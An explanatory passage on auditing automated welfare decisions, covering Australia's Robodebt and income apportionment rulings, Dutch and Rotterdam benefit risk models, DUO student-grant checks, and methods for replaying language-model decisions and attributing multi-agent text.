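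To undo the debts, the government first had to work out which ones relied on averaging. In 2019 the department told the Senate that the number of people affected was "not readily available". According to Whiteford, it later emerged that nearly 70% of the debts involved full or partial averaging. Debts like Amato's could be identified because the officer had noted the use of tax office data in the file. Such a note is much easier to search for than a reason, and it was enough to qualify a debt for the remedy.

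Whiteford writes that the Amato ruling required officials to recalculate more than 500,000 debts by hand. In December 2019 the Treasury listed the cost as a liability it could not quantify. The following year, the government cancelled the debts instead of recalculating them, even those based only partly on averaging.

The blanket remedy makes sense because the law required the government to prove each debt, and recalculating them would have meant finding payslips up to nine years old for hundreds of thousands of people, many of whose employers had closed or thrown the records away. Including partly averaged debts was more generous, since some of their fortnights may have rested on good evidence. But a total that includes even one averaged fortnight is unproved, and separating the averaged fortnights from the others would have meant reopening each file.

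Some of these people may still have owed money. Carney describes the scheme's 794,000 debts, raised against 526,000 people, as "legally unfounded and false". The method made them all legally unfounded. Many were also false, but not necessarily all, because a person can owe money that a bad calculation fails to prove. Amato and Masterton turned out to owe almost nothing, but lawyers had picked their cases to test the scheme, so they may not be typical. Some of the others had probably hidden income, like the second person in the example. No one can now say how many, because there was no reason to find out once the debts were cancelled. For an individual averaged debt, a careful reviewer would write "unlawful and not proved", and would write "no debt" only if payslips or employer records supported it.

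### Compensation and the findings against officials

The class action settlement of November 2020 consisted of A$721 million in refunds to 373,000 people, A$398 million in cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. Class members later appealed, arguing that the compensation was inadequate. The government settled the appeal in 2025, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Carney.

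The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015, during work on the cabinet submission that led to Robodebt, and that Wilson's corrupt conduct also consisted of intentionally misleading others. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reported that former prime minister Scott Morrison was among the four cleared. The NACC found too little admissible evidence for criminal offences, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions made during its investigation.

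These findings concern a different question from the arithmetic. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if every official had acted honestly, so its unlawfulness alone did not show that anyone had been dishonest.

### Income apportionment, the older practice

Robodebt divided a year's pay by the number of fortnights. For much longer, Centrelink had also been spreading the pay from individual payslips evenly over two or more fortnights. It used this method, called "income apportionment", when a payslip did not match Centrelink's own fortnights or show the exact days worked, as the Department of Social Services' *Do you have a Centrelink debt?* (2026) explains.

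The statute required officials to count income in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Officials could spread pay by the day within one fortnight, but they also spread it across several, which the statute did not allow. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, examined the practice in 2023, and the government conceded that it had been unlawful from at least 2003 until the law changed in December 2020. Rudge and O'Donovan (2026), in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, note that the Ombudsman found officials apportioning pay even when they had confirmed evidence of when the person had earned it. The department estimated that the practice affected up to 1.7 million people and A$2.9 billion of debt. Ministers, in the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal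 Court decision*, called the practice a genuine misreading of the law and put the median affected debt at A$330 and the average age of a debt at 19 years.

Matthew Chaplin's case shows how apportionment could put earnings in the wrong fortnight. He worked irregular hours at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance in 2014 and 2015. His working week ran from Monday to Sunday, but his benefit fortnight ended on a Wednesday. For the week of 4 to 10 August 2014 he earned A$473.55, and his payslip gave the hours but not the days. Apportionment would put three-sevenths of this (A$202.95) in the fortnight that ended on 6 August and four-sevenths (A$270.60) in the next one. If he worked only at the weekend, the whole sum belonged in the second fortnight.

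This is the same kind of error as Robodebt's but much smaller, because apportioning a payslip misplaces income by days, while averaging an annual total can misplace it by months. When officials recalculated a sample of apportioned debts by counting pay in the fortnight when the person received it, the total fell by only about 7%. Increases and decreases in individual debts can cancel out in a total, and the date of payment is a substitute for the unknown date of work, but the figure suggests that an unlawful method can produce roughly correct totals.

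### Chaplin and the missing dates

Chaplin had mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, and the tax office's data showed the difference in 2019. Centrelink raised a debt of A$911.98. By then his employer no longer had records of the days he had worked. Chaplin had handed over all his payslips, and the department accepted that he had earned the money on the days he worked, but for some of the weeks he worked, nobody could tell which fortnight those days fell in.

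The department gave up apportionment and proposed to count such pay in the fortnight when Chaplin received it, which reduced the debt to A$806.16. Chaplin argued that if officials could not tell when he had earned a sum, they could not count it at all. In July 2025, the Full Federal Court sided with the department by two to one. Justice Kennett, dissenting, reasoned that entitlement to a benefit has a "single correct answer", which cannot change because somebody loses a document. He concluded that an official who does not know the right fortnight cannot be satisfied that a debt of a given size exists, and should not demand it.

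In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected Chaplin's appeal on 17 June 2026. The court read the income test as instructions to an official who has to reach a result with the information available. Under the law, income "is to be taken into account", and the judges could not accept that Parliament meant officials to ignore money they knew a person had received just because they could not date the work. Officials therefore had to use the earliest event they could establish. If they could date the payment but not the work, they had to count the income when the person received it.

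Rudge and O'Donovan had argued for the other result before the judgment. They pointed out that Chaplin's under-reporting did not cause the gap in the evidence. He did not have to keep a diary of his shifts, and employers have to keep such records for seven years at most, but Parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts in 2016. The choice of fortnight can also affect more than one payment, because students build up credits in fortnights when they earn little and use them later. A wrong guess about one week can therefore alter the debt for several months. The High Court answered partly that a person should not gain from having given incorrect information. That reasoning fits Chaplin, but it applies less well to someone who reported correctly and whose records have since disappeared.

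*Chaplin* does not make Robodebt's averaging lawful. The High Court's rule still requires an official to be satisfied that the person earned or received the income in a particular fortnight. Unlike a dated payslip, an annual tax total cannot establish that.

Before the High Court ruled, the Australian Parliament passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, which retrospectively made both apportionment and the date-of-payment method lawful. The Act, in force from 5 December 2025, also set up a scheme under which people with affected debts can apply for a one-off payment. The Department of Social Services confirmed in its *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* that the scheme pays up to A$600 for each eligible debt.

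Rudge and O'Donovan explain that the payments, from A$200 to A$600, reflect the average gap between the two methods in a sample of debts. They object that this might compensate people for one unlawful method by comparing it with another. The High Court's ruling largely resolves that objection where the dates of work are unknown, but an average can still be far from what a particular person lost. Anyone who accepts the money also gives up further claims against the government.

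The Act also has no procedure for people with criminal convictions. Prosecutors identified 159 people charged between May 2018 and May 2023 whose debts were affected by apportionment. That count excludes the preceding 15 years. Courts may have relied on debts that were too high when sentencing these people. Rudge and O'Donovan argue that making the calculation lawful afterwards does not make such a conviction sound. To test a conviction, a reviewer would have to recalculate the debt under the law that applied at the time, using whatever payslips still exist.

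## Rebuilding and rerunning a lost model

Anyone can redo Robodebt's division by hand. A risk model is harder to check because its rule consists of many numbers that software fitted to past cases, and nobody can work them out from a statute or manual. The most direct test is a replay, which means running the original system again on the original inputs to see whether it gives the same result.

### What a replay needs

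Suppose an agency scores every benefit application each month and sends the highest-scoring ones to caseworkers. A reviewer needs six things to check whether the system picked a particular parent's application in a given month.

| Item | What it is | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that prepares the data, calculates scores and applies exceptions | The data may enter the model in a different form, for example with a blank income read as zero |
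| Fitted weights | The numbers that training produced | The reviewer can only train a new model, which may rank people differently |
| Settings | The software version, the options and the list of indicators in use | The program may not run, or may give slightly different scores |
| Input data from that day | The person's details as the system held them then | Later corrections produce a score the person never had |
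| Selection threshold | The score or rank at which the agency started checking | The reviewer knows the score but not whether it led to a check |
| Random seed | The starting number for any random step | The reviewer cannot repeat one particular run |

A lost setting may change a score only in the third decimal place, but without the weights, the original model cannot be rerun. Two models trained on the same old cases can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular parent. The seed matters mostly during training, because once the weights are fixed, a model of this kind gives the same application the same score every time.

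A reviewer should test a rebuilt system on known results before using it on the disputed one. If 200 scores from that month survive in old spreadsheets and the rebuilt system reproduces all of them, its score for the parent is probably right too. If it reproduces only 150, the other 50 may share a feature that points to a changed field or a missing exception. An exact match shows how the system reached its result, but the inputs may still have been false or the rule unlawful.

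### The Dutch risk classification model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a trained model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefit its caseworkers would check. The state secretary for finance described the model in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Each month, before paying out, the office ran the model on its draft decisions and held back payment on the highest-scoring new or changed applications until a caseworker had dealt with them. The caseworker, not the model, decided whether the person was entitled to the money.

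Analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators, such as income, nationality or the number of people registered at an address. The software then calculated which indicators and cut-off values best separated correct from incorrect applications in a set of past examples. Staff kept adding examples and dropping indicators that no longer helped, so the weights could change from month to month. A reviewer replaying a selection from March 2016 would therefore need that month's weights.

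The examples were not a random sample of applications. The first ones came from the forerunner of the tax administration's register of fraud signals. Later ones included checks on people the office had put on a watch list, all of whose applications it examined by hand.

When parliament asked for the model in 2021, the ministry replied that it could not hand it over because it was an IT facility that nobody could turn into readable documents at the press of a button, according to the letter in the parliamentary papers of the Tweede Kamer (2021). The ministry published documents about the model instead. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) lists a 75-page data protection assessment and a 30-page description of the selection work from March 2014. A reviewer can use such documents to understand a model but cannot run them.

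### What the 2022 analysis could establish

The ministry then examined the model's output. For *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which parliament received in April 2022, officials searched the benefits system for work orders marked "high risk" and linked each one to the information the office had about the applicant at the time. They found nothing usable from 2013. For 2014 they found the work orders but could not retrieve the indicator values from the archive. The comparison of applicants therefore covers 2015 to 2019, using one mid-year run to represent each year.

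Between 2014 and 2019, caseworkers handled about 92,000 selected applications from about 79,000 people. Some 26,000 of these applications were for childcare benefit. The people behind them differed sharply from other recipients:

| Childcare benefit | Selected group | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's own annual income (average) | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
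| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |

People without Dutch nationality made up 21% of the selected group and 4% of recipients, so their share of the selected group was 5.25 times their share of recipients (21 ÷ 4). For Dutch nationals, the ratio was 0.82 (79 ÷ 96). Based on these rounded percentages, the model selected non-Dutch recipients at roughly six times the rate of Dutch recipients.

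The ministry attributed part of the overall pattern to demography, reasoning that people on low incomes receive the highest benefits and can therefore face the largest repayments. But the model estimated how likely an application was to be wrong, not how much money was at stake, so larger repayments do not by themselves explain why poorer applicants got higher scores. Demography explains the nationality gap only if non-Dutch recipients were poorer or differed in other ways that raised their scores. To test that, the officials would have had to compare Dutch and non-Dutch recipients with similar incomes and families, but they instead compared the selected group as a whole with all recipients.

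Nationality was itself also an indicator. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). The analysis highlighted a second indicator linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen number. According to the data protection assessment, this indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Half of the selected childcare applicants had a number no more than two years old, while the median for all recipients was 28 years.

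Even the original purpose of some indicators had to be guessed. The rent benefit model checked whether the rent was divisible by ten, which was true of 42% of selected applications and 6% of all applications. According to the analysis, the check was probably included because real rents are usually exact to the cent, so a round figure might mean that the applicant had not copied it from the contract.

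### One indicator and one person

Parliament had also asked how much weight each indicator carried. The ministry answered that it could not say, because the indicators worked in combination. For example, two people registered at one address may be a single parent and a child, or two adults without children, which is unusual for a childcare benefit claimant. The model therefore linked the number of residents to the number of children. Removing one indicator would also change the weights of the others.

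This answer mixes two questions. The first is how the model would have turned out if staff had never given it nationality. Answering that would require retraining the model, and the ministry's point about the other weights applies. The second is whether a particular parent's score would have been lower if the nationality field had read "Dutch" and everything else had stayed the same. A reviewer with that month's model could find out by changing that one field and rerunning the model. The effect would differ from person to person because the indicators interact, but the reviewer could still calculate it.

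Without a replay, the ministry argued from averages. It reasoned that because the selected group differed from other recipients on many indicators, someone who differed on one fewer would probably still have had one of the highest scores. That may be true for most of the group, but not for people near the cut-off. If the lowest selected score one month was 0.60, a parent who scored 0.61 would not have been selected without an indicator that added 0.02. The averages cannot show how many such parents there were.

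A reviewer cannot tell from a parent's score alone whether the office checked the application. The office started with the highest scores and checked as many applications as its staff could handle. Suppose a parent scores 0.70 and 1,200 other applications score higher. Caseworkers check the parent's application if they can take 1,500 that month, but if they can take only 1,000, the office pays without a check. The office also skipped applications in which nothing had changed, those already under objection and those it had checked recently. A reviewer therefore needs the full ranking, the number of available staff and the list of exceptions to know what a score of 0.70 led to.

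### Tracing where the scores went

In December 2021 the state secretary told parliament that the office had not used the model in its group investigations of suspected fraud. Four months later, a successor corrected this statement. Staff had added risk scores to the assessments that led to such investigations, and had used the scores to pick addresses for joint inspections with municipalities and other agencies. The office hired a consultancy to find out how far the scores had spread.

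PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) drew on 2,318 documents, interviews with 56 employees and an earlier search of 46 shared mailboxes. Of 79 surviving assessments of possible organised fraud, 41 contained scores, covering more than 9,000 people. In three of them, the scores helped to trigger a group investigation. The final reports on those three cases do not record how many people then lost benefit. In the joint inspections, the office put forward 107 addresses at least partly because of a score, and for 56 the score was the only reason. Eleven of the 107 cases led to a change in somebody's benefit.

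PwC could not establish how widely the scores had spread. Colleagues within the office who asked for scores usually got them, and nobody kept a list. Employees said they had refused requests from outside, and the shared mailboxes contained no sign of wider sharing. But PwC did not search personal mailboxes, an obvious place for informal requests. It also accepted the information it received without checking it, and employees of the office and the tax administration wrote the queries behind its figures.

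Those figures include the outcomes of the 92,882 applications that the model selected between 2014 and 2019. Caseworkers lowered the benefit in 61,591 of them (66%) and raised it in 5,929 (6%). These outcomes do not show that the model was good at finding errors, because caseworkers knew that the applications had scored high, although they could not see the scores or the reasons for them, and interviewees told PwC that some may have searched extra hard for a fault. Until late 2019 the office also applied the rules so strictly that a parent could lose the whole benefit over a small unpaid contribution. The figures also do not show how many errors the same caseworkers would have found in other applications, or whether selection itself led to harsher treatment, which researchers examined in 2024.

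### Rotterdam's model, which journalists could run

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a working copy of a different Dutch risk model. Rotterdam used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and on average selected about 1,000 of the highest-ranked for investigation each year. The project involved more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this much access, including the code and the trained model file. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent charts of each variable in a web file whose source code turned out to contain the data, without names or postcodes.

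The model uses 315 variables, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. The program runs each person's data through 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions whose answers lead to a value. Each tree corrects for errors in the previous ones, and the program combines the values into a score between 0 and 1. Nobody could tell how the model treats women or parents by reading 500 trees, but with the file, the journalists could enter any data they liked and look at the scores.

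They first scored the real people in the training data and compared groups, such as men and women. They then made two copies of the data, one with everyone set to male and one with everyone set to female, and left all other fields unchanged, so any difference in scores between the copies came from the gender field. They treated the top tenth of scores as high risk, as the city's own evaluation code did.

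The two comparisons could produce quite different results. In the real data, parents' share of the high-risk group was nearly 1.7 times their share of the full dataset. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other things that parents have in common. Women's scores averaged 0.01 higher in the real data, but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, because other traits partly offset the effect of gender in the real data.

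Language had a larger effect. With all the relevant fields set to poor Dutch, people were about 2.2 times as likely to land in the high-risk group as with the fields set to good Dutch. Age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When the journalists combined traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. Its code included a script to check for such disparities, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

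The journalists reran the model but could not reproduce a real selection, because they did not have data on the whole welfare population from any one day. They therefore could not say whether a particular person would have made the list in 2020. The training data were a poor substitute for the population data. About half the people in them had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880. Some of the invented people were implausible, such as someone over 60 with a small child. A second, artificial dataset gave mostly similar results, which suggests that the main patterns do not depend on these quirks.

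The journalists also did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could show that the model gave some groups higher scores, but not whether it was wrong about those groups more often. Because Rotterdam retrained the model every year, the results apply to the 2020–2021 version. About 70% of the variables were the same in the 2017–2018 version, but the weights may have been very different.

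Simpler systems are easier to recover. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities scored benefit recipients with a spreadsheet and a script called the "fraudescorekaart". Lighthouse Reports describes in *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* how it obtained the files and reconstructed the calculation.

### Replaying a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same input. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, then usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a benefits office used such a model in 2024 to recommend whether to approve applications, and kept only the recommendations.

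A reviewer who wants to rerun a past decision first needs the same model. Providers retire old versions, and a product can keep its name while the provider replaces the model behind it. If the office that made the decision ran a downloadable model on its own computers, the reviewer may be able to load the same file. If the office paid for access to a provider's model, the reviewer can use that model only if the provider still has the old version and will run it.

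The reviewer also needs the full prompt, which is usually much longer than what the caseworker typed. It includes standing instructions from the office or its software supplier, earlier messages, and any documents or search results the system added. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing of Sealed QA* (2026) similarly defines a run of a question-answering agent by the request, the sources available, the order in which the agent saw them, the limit on its work, and the version of each source. If a web page has changed since 2024, the replay has a different input, even if the caseworker's question is the same.

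Finally, the reviewer has to account for randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a less probable word. At zero, it always takes the most probable word, which should give the same answer every time. Even then, answers can vary a little, because providers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which word ranks first when two are nearly tied. Offices that use these models rarely have on file the seed, the number used to reproduce the random draws, so the reviewer has to run the case many times and count how often each answer appears.

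Suppose the reviewer recovers everything except the seed and runs the case 100 times, and the model recommends refusal 82 times and approval 18 times. Allowing for chance, the true refusal rate is probably between 73% and 88%, so the original refusal was a typical result for this input. If none of the 100 runs had ended in refusal, the true rate would probably be below 3%, and the reviewer should suspect a mistake in the reconstruction, such as the wrong version of the model.

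The count does not show why the original run ended in refusal. Suppose the application mentioned a foreign nationality. The reviewer deletes that detail, runs the case another 100 times, and gets 60 refusals and 40 approvals. Mentioning the nationality makes refusal more likely, but the applicant wants to know whether it caused the original refusal.

Imagine pairing each of the 82 refusals with the result that the same random draws would have given without the nationality. There are only 60 refusals to pair them with, so at least 82 − 60 = 22 must go with an approval. There are only 40 approvals, so at most 40 can. The chance that the applicant would have been approved without the nationality therefore lies between:

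22 ÷ 82 = 27% and 40 ÷ 82 = 49%

More runs would make the 82 and the 60 more precise but would not close this range unless the reviewer could also control the random draws. Asking the model why it recommended refusal does not help either, because the answer is new text, not a record of the original run.

Replays can sometimes fill in a missing part of the prompt. Suppose the office changed its standing instructions during 2024 and nobody recorded the date. If the old instructions lead to refusal in 82% of runs and the new ones in 41%, a refusal favours the old ones by a likelihood ratio of 2. That is weak evidence, but three refusals on the same day, in separate cases with the same refusal rates, would give a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

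### Recovering which agent wrote what

In some systems, several language-model agents pass work to one another. If the logs are gone, a reviewer may not know which agent wrote which part of the result. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on identifying each agent's contribution from the final text alone. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests in full.

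Each agent gets a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words the agent writes. A reader does not notice, but an auditor with the list of keys can calculate how well each stretch of text matches each key. The auditor moves a window along the text, looks for points where the best-matching key changes, and assigns the text between those points to an agent.

The researchers tried this with four to six agents in three arrangements: a chain, a star around one coordinator, and a tree. The method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the words and word parts to the right agent. Commercial language models that had to guess from the text alone got less than a third right. The best older text-marking method reached 84% in one arrangement, so the improvement over older methods was modest.

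A harder test used transcripts of failed tasks and required the auditor to name the agent responsible for the failure. Three standard procedures named the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases when the transcripts were complete, but in only 0% to 4.17% after the researchers removed the agents' names. Using the hidden marks raised this to between 21.51% and 24.45%, so an auditor who relied on them would still blame the wrong agent about three times out of four.

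The method works only if somebody built the marks in before the agents wrote the text, so it can't help with older decisions. It also assumes the agents' operators cooperate, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the marks. The researchers tested their own tool, and nobody else has yet repeated the work in these papers. Even a perfect result would identify who wrote a passage but not why.

*Auditable Agents* also explains why recovery cannot replace certain log entries. For example, suppose an agent must have a person's approval before it sends an email. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed that rule, however many other events it contains. Recording such information at the time can add little delay. A tool from the same research group, which checks and logs each action before the agent takes it, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

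## Comparing people who were selected with people who were not

When nobody can rerun a model, a reviewer can still compare what happened to the people it selected with what happened to a comparison group, whose cases were handled another way. This does not explain any single decision, but it can show that a group lost more money, or came under suspicion more often, than it would have if its cases had been handled the other way.

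The two groups should have as much as possible in common apart from how their cases reached a caseworker. They should have applied for the same benefit, under the same rules and in the same years, because an office that became stricter in 2016 will seem harsher towards a group with more cases from that year. Their applications should also have been equally likely to contain errors. If caseworkers cut the benefit in 60 of 100 applications that a model picked and in 30 of 100 random ones, they may have been harder on the model's picks, or the model may have picked more applications with errors.

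The right comparison group depends on the question. A reviewer asking whether caseworkers were harsher towards people the model picked needs to compare them with people who reached a caseworker in some other way. Checking whether the selection itself was unequal requires including everyone who could have been picked.

### Two routes to a caseworker

The Dutch benefits office's risk model sent 26,054 childcare applications to caseworkers, and 10,181 of them (39%) ended with the benefit stopped, according to the office's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2024). In 6,699 of those 10,181 cases, staff had asked the parent for information but had not sent a reminder.

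In December 2024, the office published *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, which compares applications picked by the model with applications picked by other checks. Staff reviewed the files of 1,200 applications from each group, half for childcare benefit and half for rent benefit. The childcare comparison group was made up of applications that the office had checked because the amount was high, which it regarded as a sign of risk. The rent comparison group was made up of people whom a caseworker had previously marked for a manual check of any later change.

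The office chose the applications by their outcome. For each benefit and each route, it took 100 cases in which the benefit stopped, 100 with a cut of at least the average size (45% for childcare, 42.5% for rent), 100 with a smaller cut, 100 with no change and 100 with an increase. It took another 100 from people whom the recovery organisation had recognised as victims. For each year, it took equal numbers from both routes so that changes in the guidelines would affect both alike.

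The staff who read the files knew the systems but had never handled one of the model's cases. The office told them to record what the original caseworker had done and not to judge it. It had decided in advance which steps helped or hurt an applicant, counting a telephone call as helpful and a missing reminder as harmful. This left less room for hindsight bias, but also meant nobody asked whether a particular cut was reasonable.

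Two professors, the social psychologist Rick van Baaren and the statistician Peter van der Heijden, reviewed the design and the results. They also chaired the working group's meetings and helped interpret the findings, so they were not entirely independent reviewers.

| Childcare benefit | Picked by the model | Picked for a high amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder sent after no reply or an incomplete one | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
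| Same, only where the benefit stopped | 6 of 88 (7%) | 6 of 53 (11%) |
| Marked "treat differently" afterwards | 233 of 600 (39%) | 186 of 600 (31%) |
| Same, only where the benefit stopped | 91 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| Objection or request for revision succeeded | 46 of 67 (69%) | 51 of 81 (63%) |

The office concluded that it had no indication that people selected by the model were treated more harshly afterwards, and that many of the differences it found favoured them.

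### How well the conclusion holds up

Parents whom the model picked got reminders far more often overall than parents it did not pick, which seems to support the office. That advantage disappears in cases where the office was about to stop the benefit, and hardly anyone in either group got a reminder. Reminders mattered most in these cases because the law allowed the office to stop the benefit only after the deadline in the reminder had passed. According to the study, staff in some work processes sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same moment, which the law did not allow.

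Staff also telephoned more often about the model's cases, making 140 calls for 1,200 cases, compared with 83 for the comparison groups. However, 38 of the 57 extra calls concerned rent benefit, for which the study calls the comparison group unsuitable. The office had recently checked the people in that group and often still had their papers, so it requested information in only 12 of 600 cases, compared with 423 of 600 for the model's group. The study suggests that the childcare comparison group might serve for rent benefit too, because the model's cases looked much the same for both benefits. This argument is weak because it does not show how staff treated rent applications that reached them by another route, so only the childcare comparison provides usable evidence.

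The clearest difference in that half is the "treat differently" mark, which sent every later application or change to a caseworker. Among parents who lost the whole benefit, 91 of 100 in the model's group got the mark, against 51 of 100 in the comparison group, a gap far too large to be chance. Among parents whose benefit stayed the same or rose, the comparison group got it more often (47 of 200 against 10 of 200), so the combined totals understate the gap among parents who lost the whole benefit. The office points out that the mark rarely led to new demands for evidence, and concludes that there is no sign of later harm. But having every change checked manually seems to be a harm in itself.

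Other measures support the office's conclusion. Within a year of the check, the office had entered 28 people from the model's group and 34 from the comparison groups in the register of fraud signals, and it passed very few files to fraud teams. However, the study omits a more serious consequence. After 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare selections (12%), the parent received a label for intent or gross negligence, which could rule out a personal payment plan. The office had no matching figure for the comparison group because the label was not visible in the files it examined.

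The readers found no mention of nationality in any file. The study infers from this that nationality played no part in the manual checks, but a caseworker can react to a foreign name without leaving a trace in the file.

The office's sample also can't be used to tell whether parents picked by the model lost their benefit more often, because the office took 100 stopped benefits from each route. The sample would have looked the same if caseworkers had stopped 39% of the cases picked by the model and 15% of the others.

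Even if the two routes matched perfectly, both could be unsound. In both, applications that the office considered risky went to caseworkers who applied the rules very strictly. About two thirds of objections and requests for revision succeeded in both childcare groups. Leaving aside parents whom the office had included because they were recognised victims, the recovery organisation had recognised 146 of 500 parents in the model's group and 145 of 500 in the other. Those shares do not describe all childcare parents, and a parent may have been recognised for a different year, but they suggest that both routes had serious faults.

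In a note dated 6 December 2024, the professors themselves wrote that staff may have been needlessly harsh towards applicants in all the groups. They advised the office to work out what "harshness" means and what causes it. The possible causes they listed include work instructions, leadership, caseworkers' own biases, and the mix of correct and faulty applications that a caseworker sees.

The study also expressly did not assess whether the model was right to pick anyone. A parent picked partly because of nationality might otherwise have faced no check at all, rather than a check by another route. If every check was harsh, being picked was itself the harm, and comparing two kinds of check cannot detect it.

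### Checks on Dutch student grants

To see whether selection was unequal, a reviewer has to compare the people selected with everyone else. The non-profit Algorithm Audit did this for DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO gave each of them a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then worked through the list of scored students and chose whom to check, usually with a home visit.

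In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. But students who hire a lawyer are not a fair sample, and DUO did not hold data on students' origins. Algorithm Audit's first report on the subject, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), rejected using the share of migrants in each postcode instead, because students in a neighbourhood may differ from the other residents.

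Statistics Netherlands later linked DUO's past selections to its own data on where students and their parents were born. To protect privacy, it released only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to show that 22.0% of the 248,650 grant holders in February 2014 had a non-European migration background, compared with 63.2% of the 2,810 whom staff picked for a check. Staff picked about 3.2% of students with such a background and about 0.5% of students of Dutch origin, a ratio of 6.2.

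The totals also show that most of the gap arose after the scoring, when staff chose students, so a reviewer who had only replayed the scoring would have missed most of it. The risk score put students with a non-European background in a high-risk category 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Among students rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to pick one with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials, and explaining how the gap arose at this stage was outside its remit. The instructions are a likely cause, because they told staff to look for students registered close to their parents, a factor already in the score, and to leave out student houses.

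The result depends on how the reviewer defines the groups. In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label (a ratio of 0.9), although staff picked them 3.6 times as often. Many students born outside Europe had no known parental address, and DUO's system put them in an "unknown" category instead of a high one. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories, but this was not visible in the average for the combined group.

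A neutral rule that disadvantages one group can be lawful in Europe if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for DUO's criteria and ruled the processing unlawful. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

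A ratio of 6.2 gives only a rough probability for any one student. If staff had picked students with a non-European background at the same rate as those of Dutch origin, they would have picked 1 for every 6.2 they did pick. The other 5.2, or 84%, were extra, but the totals don't show which students those were.

### Errors that come to light only through a check

DUO considered its method effective. In 2014 it found misuse among 38.9% of the students it picked, compared with 3.6% in a random sample. This difference does not show that students with a non-European background misused the grant more often, because a case is labelled "correct" or "misuse" only if somebody has checked it. This is called the selective labels problem. Holstege and colleagues had labels for 3,179 of the 298,882 students.

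Suppose two groups each have 50,000 students and a misuse rate of 4%. If the agency checks a random 3% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, it will find about 60 offenders in the first and 10 in the second. Anyone who compares only these counts will think the first group is six times as dishonest. A model trained on those cases would repeat the error and direct even more checks to the first group.

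Comparing success rates among the students checked does not solve the problem either. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be picked for a check, but only 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found nothing wrong. Once picked, they were therefore about half as likely to be cleared (3.0 ÷ 6.2). The figures are consistent with these students misusing the grant more often, staff picking the two groups on different grounds, or visitors judging these students more strictly.

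A random sample avoids the problem because people are chosen for checks regardless of suspicion. But the sample must have been taken at the time, because inspectors can't now find out where a student was living in 2014. DUO and the government's auditors had drawn such samples, of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, to estimate how much misuse remained. Algorithm Audit reused them to test the criteria behind the risk score. Some distance bands were linked to misuse in both years. Type of education was linked to it only in 2014, and age in neither year.

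The samples were too small to compare misuse by origin. A rate of 3.6% among 387 students means 14 offenders. If 22% of the sample, about 85 students, had a non-European background, perhaps three of them were offenders, and the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. After the scandal broke, DUO was told to pick students at random, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. If it keeps the results, future reviewers will have a better sample.

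### Which selection rule explains a gap in US tax audits

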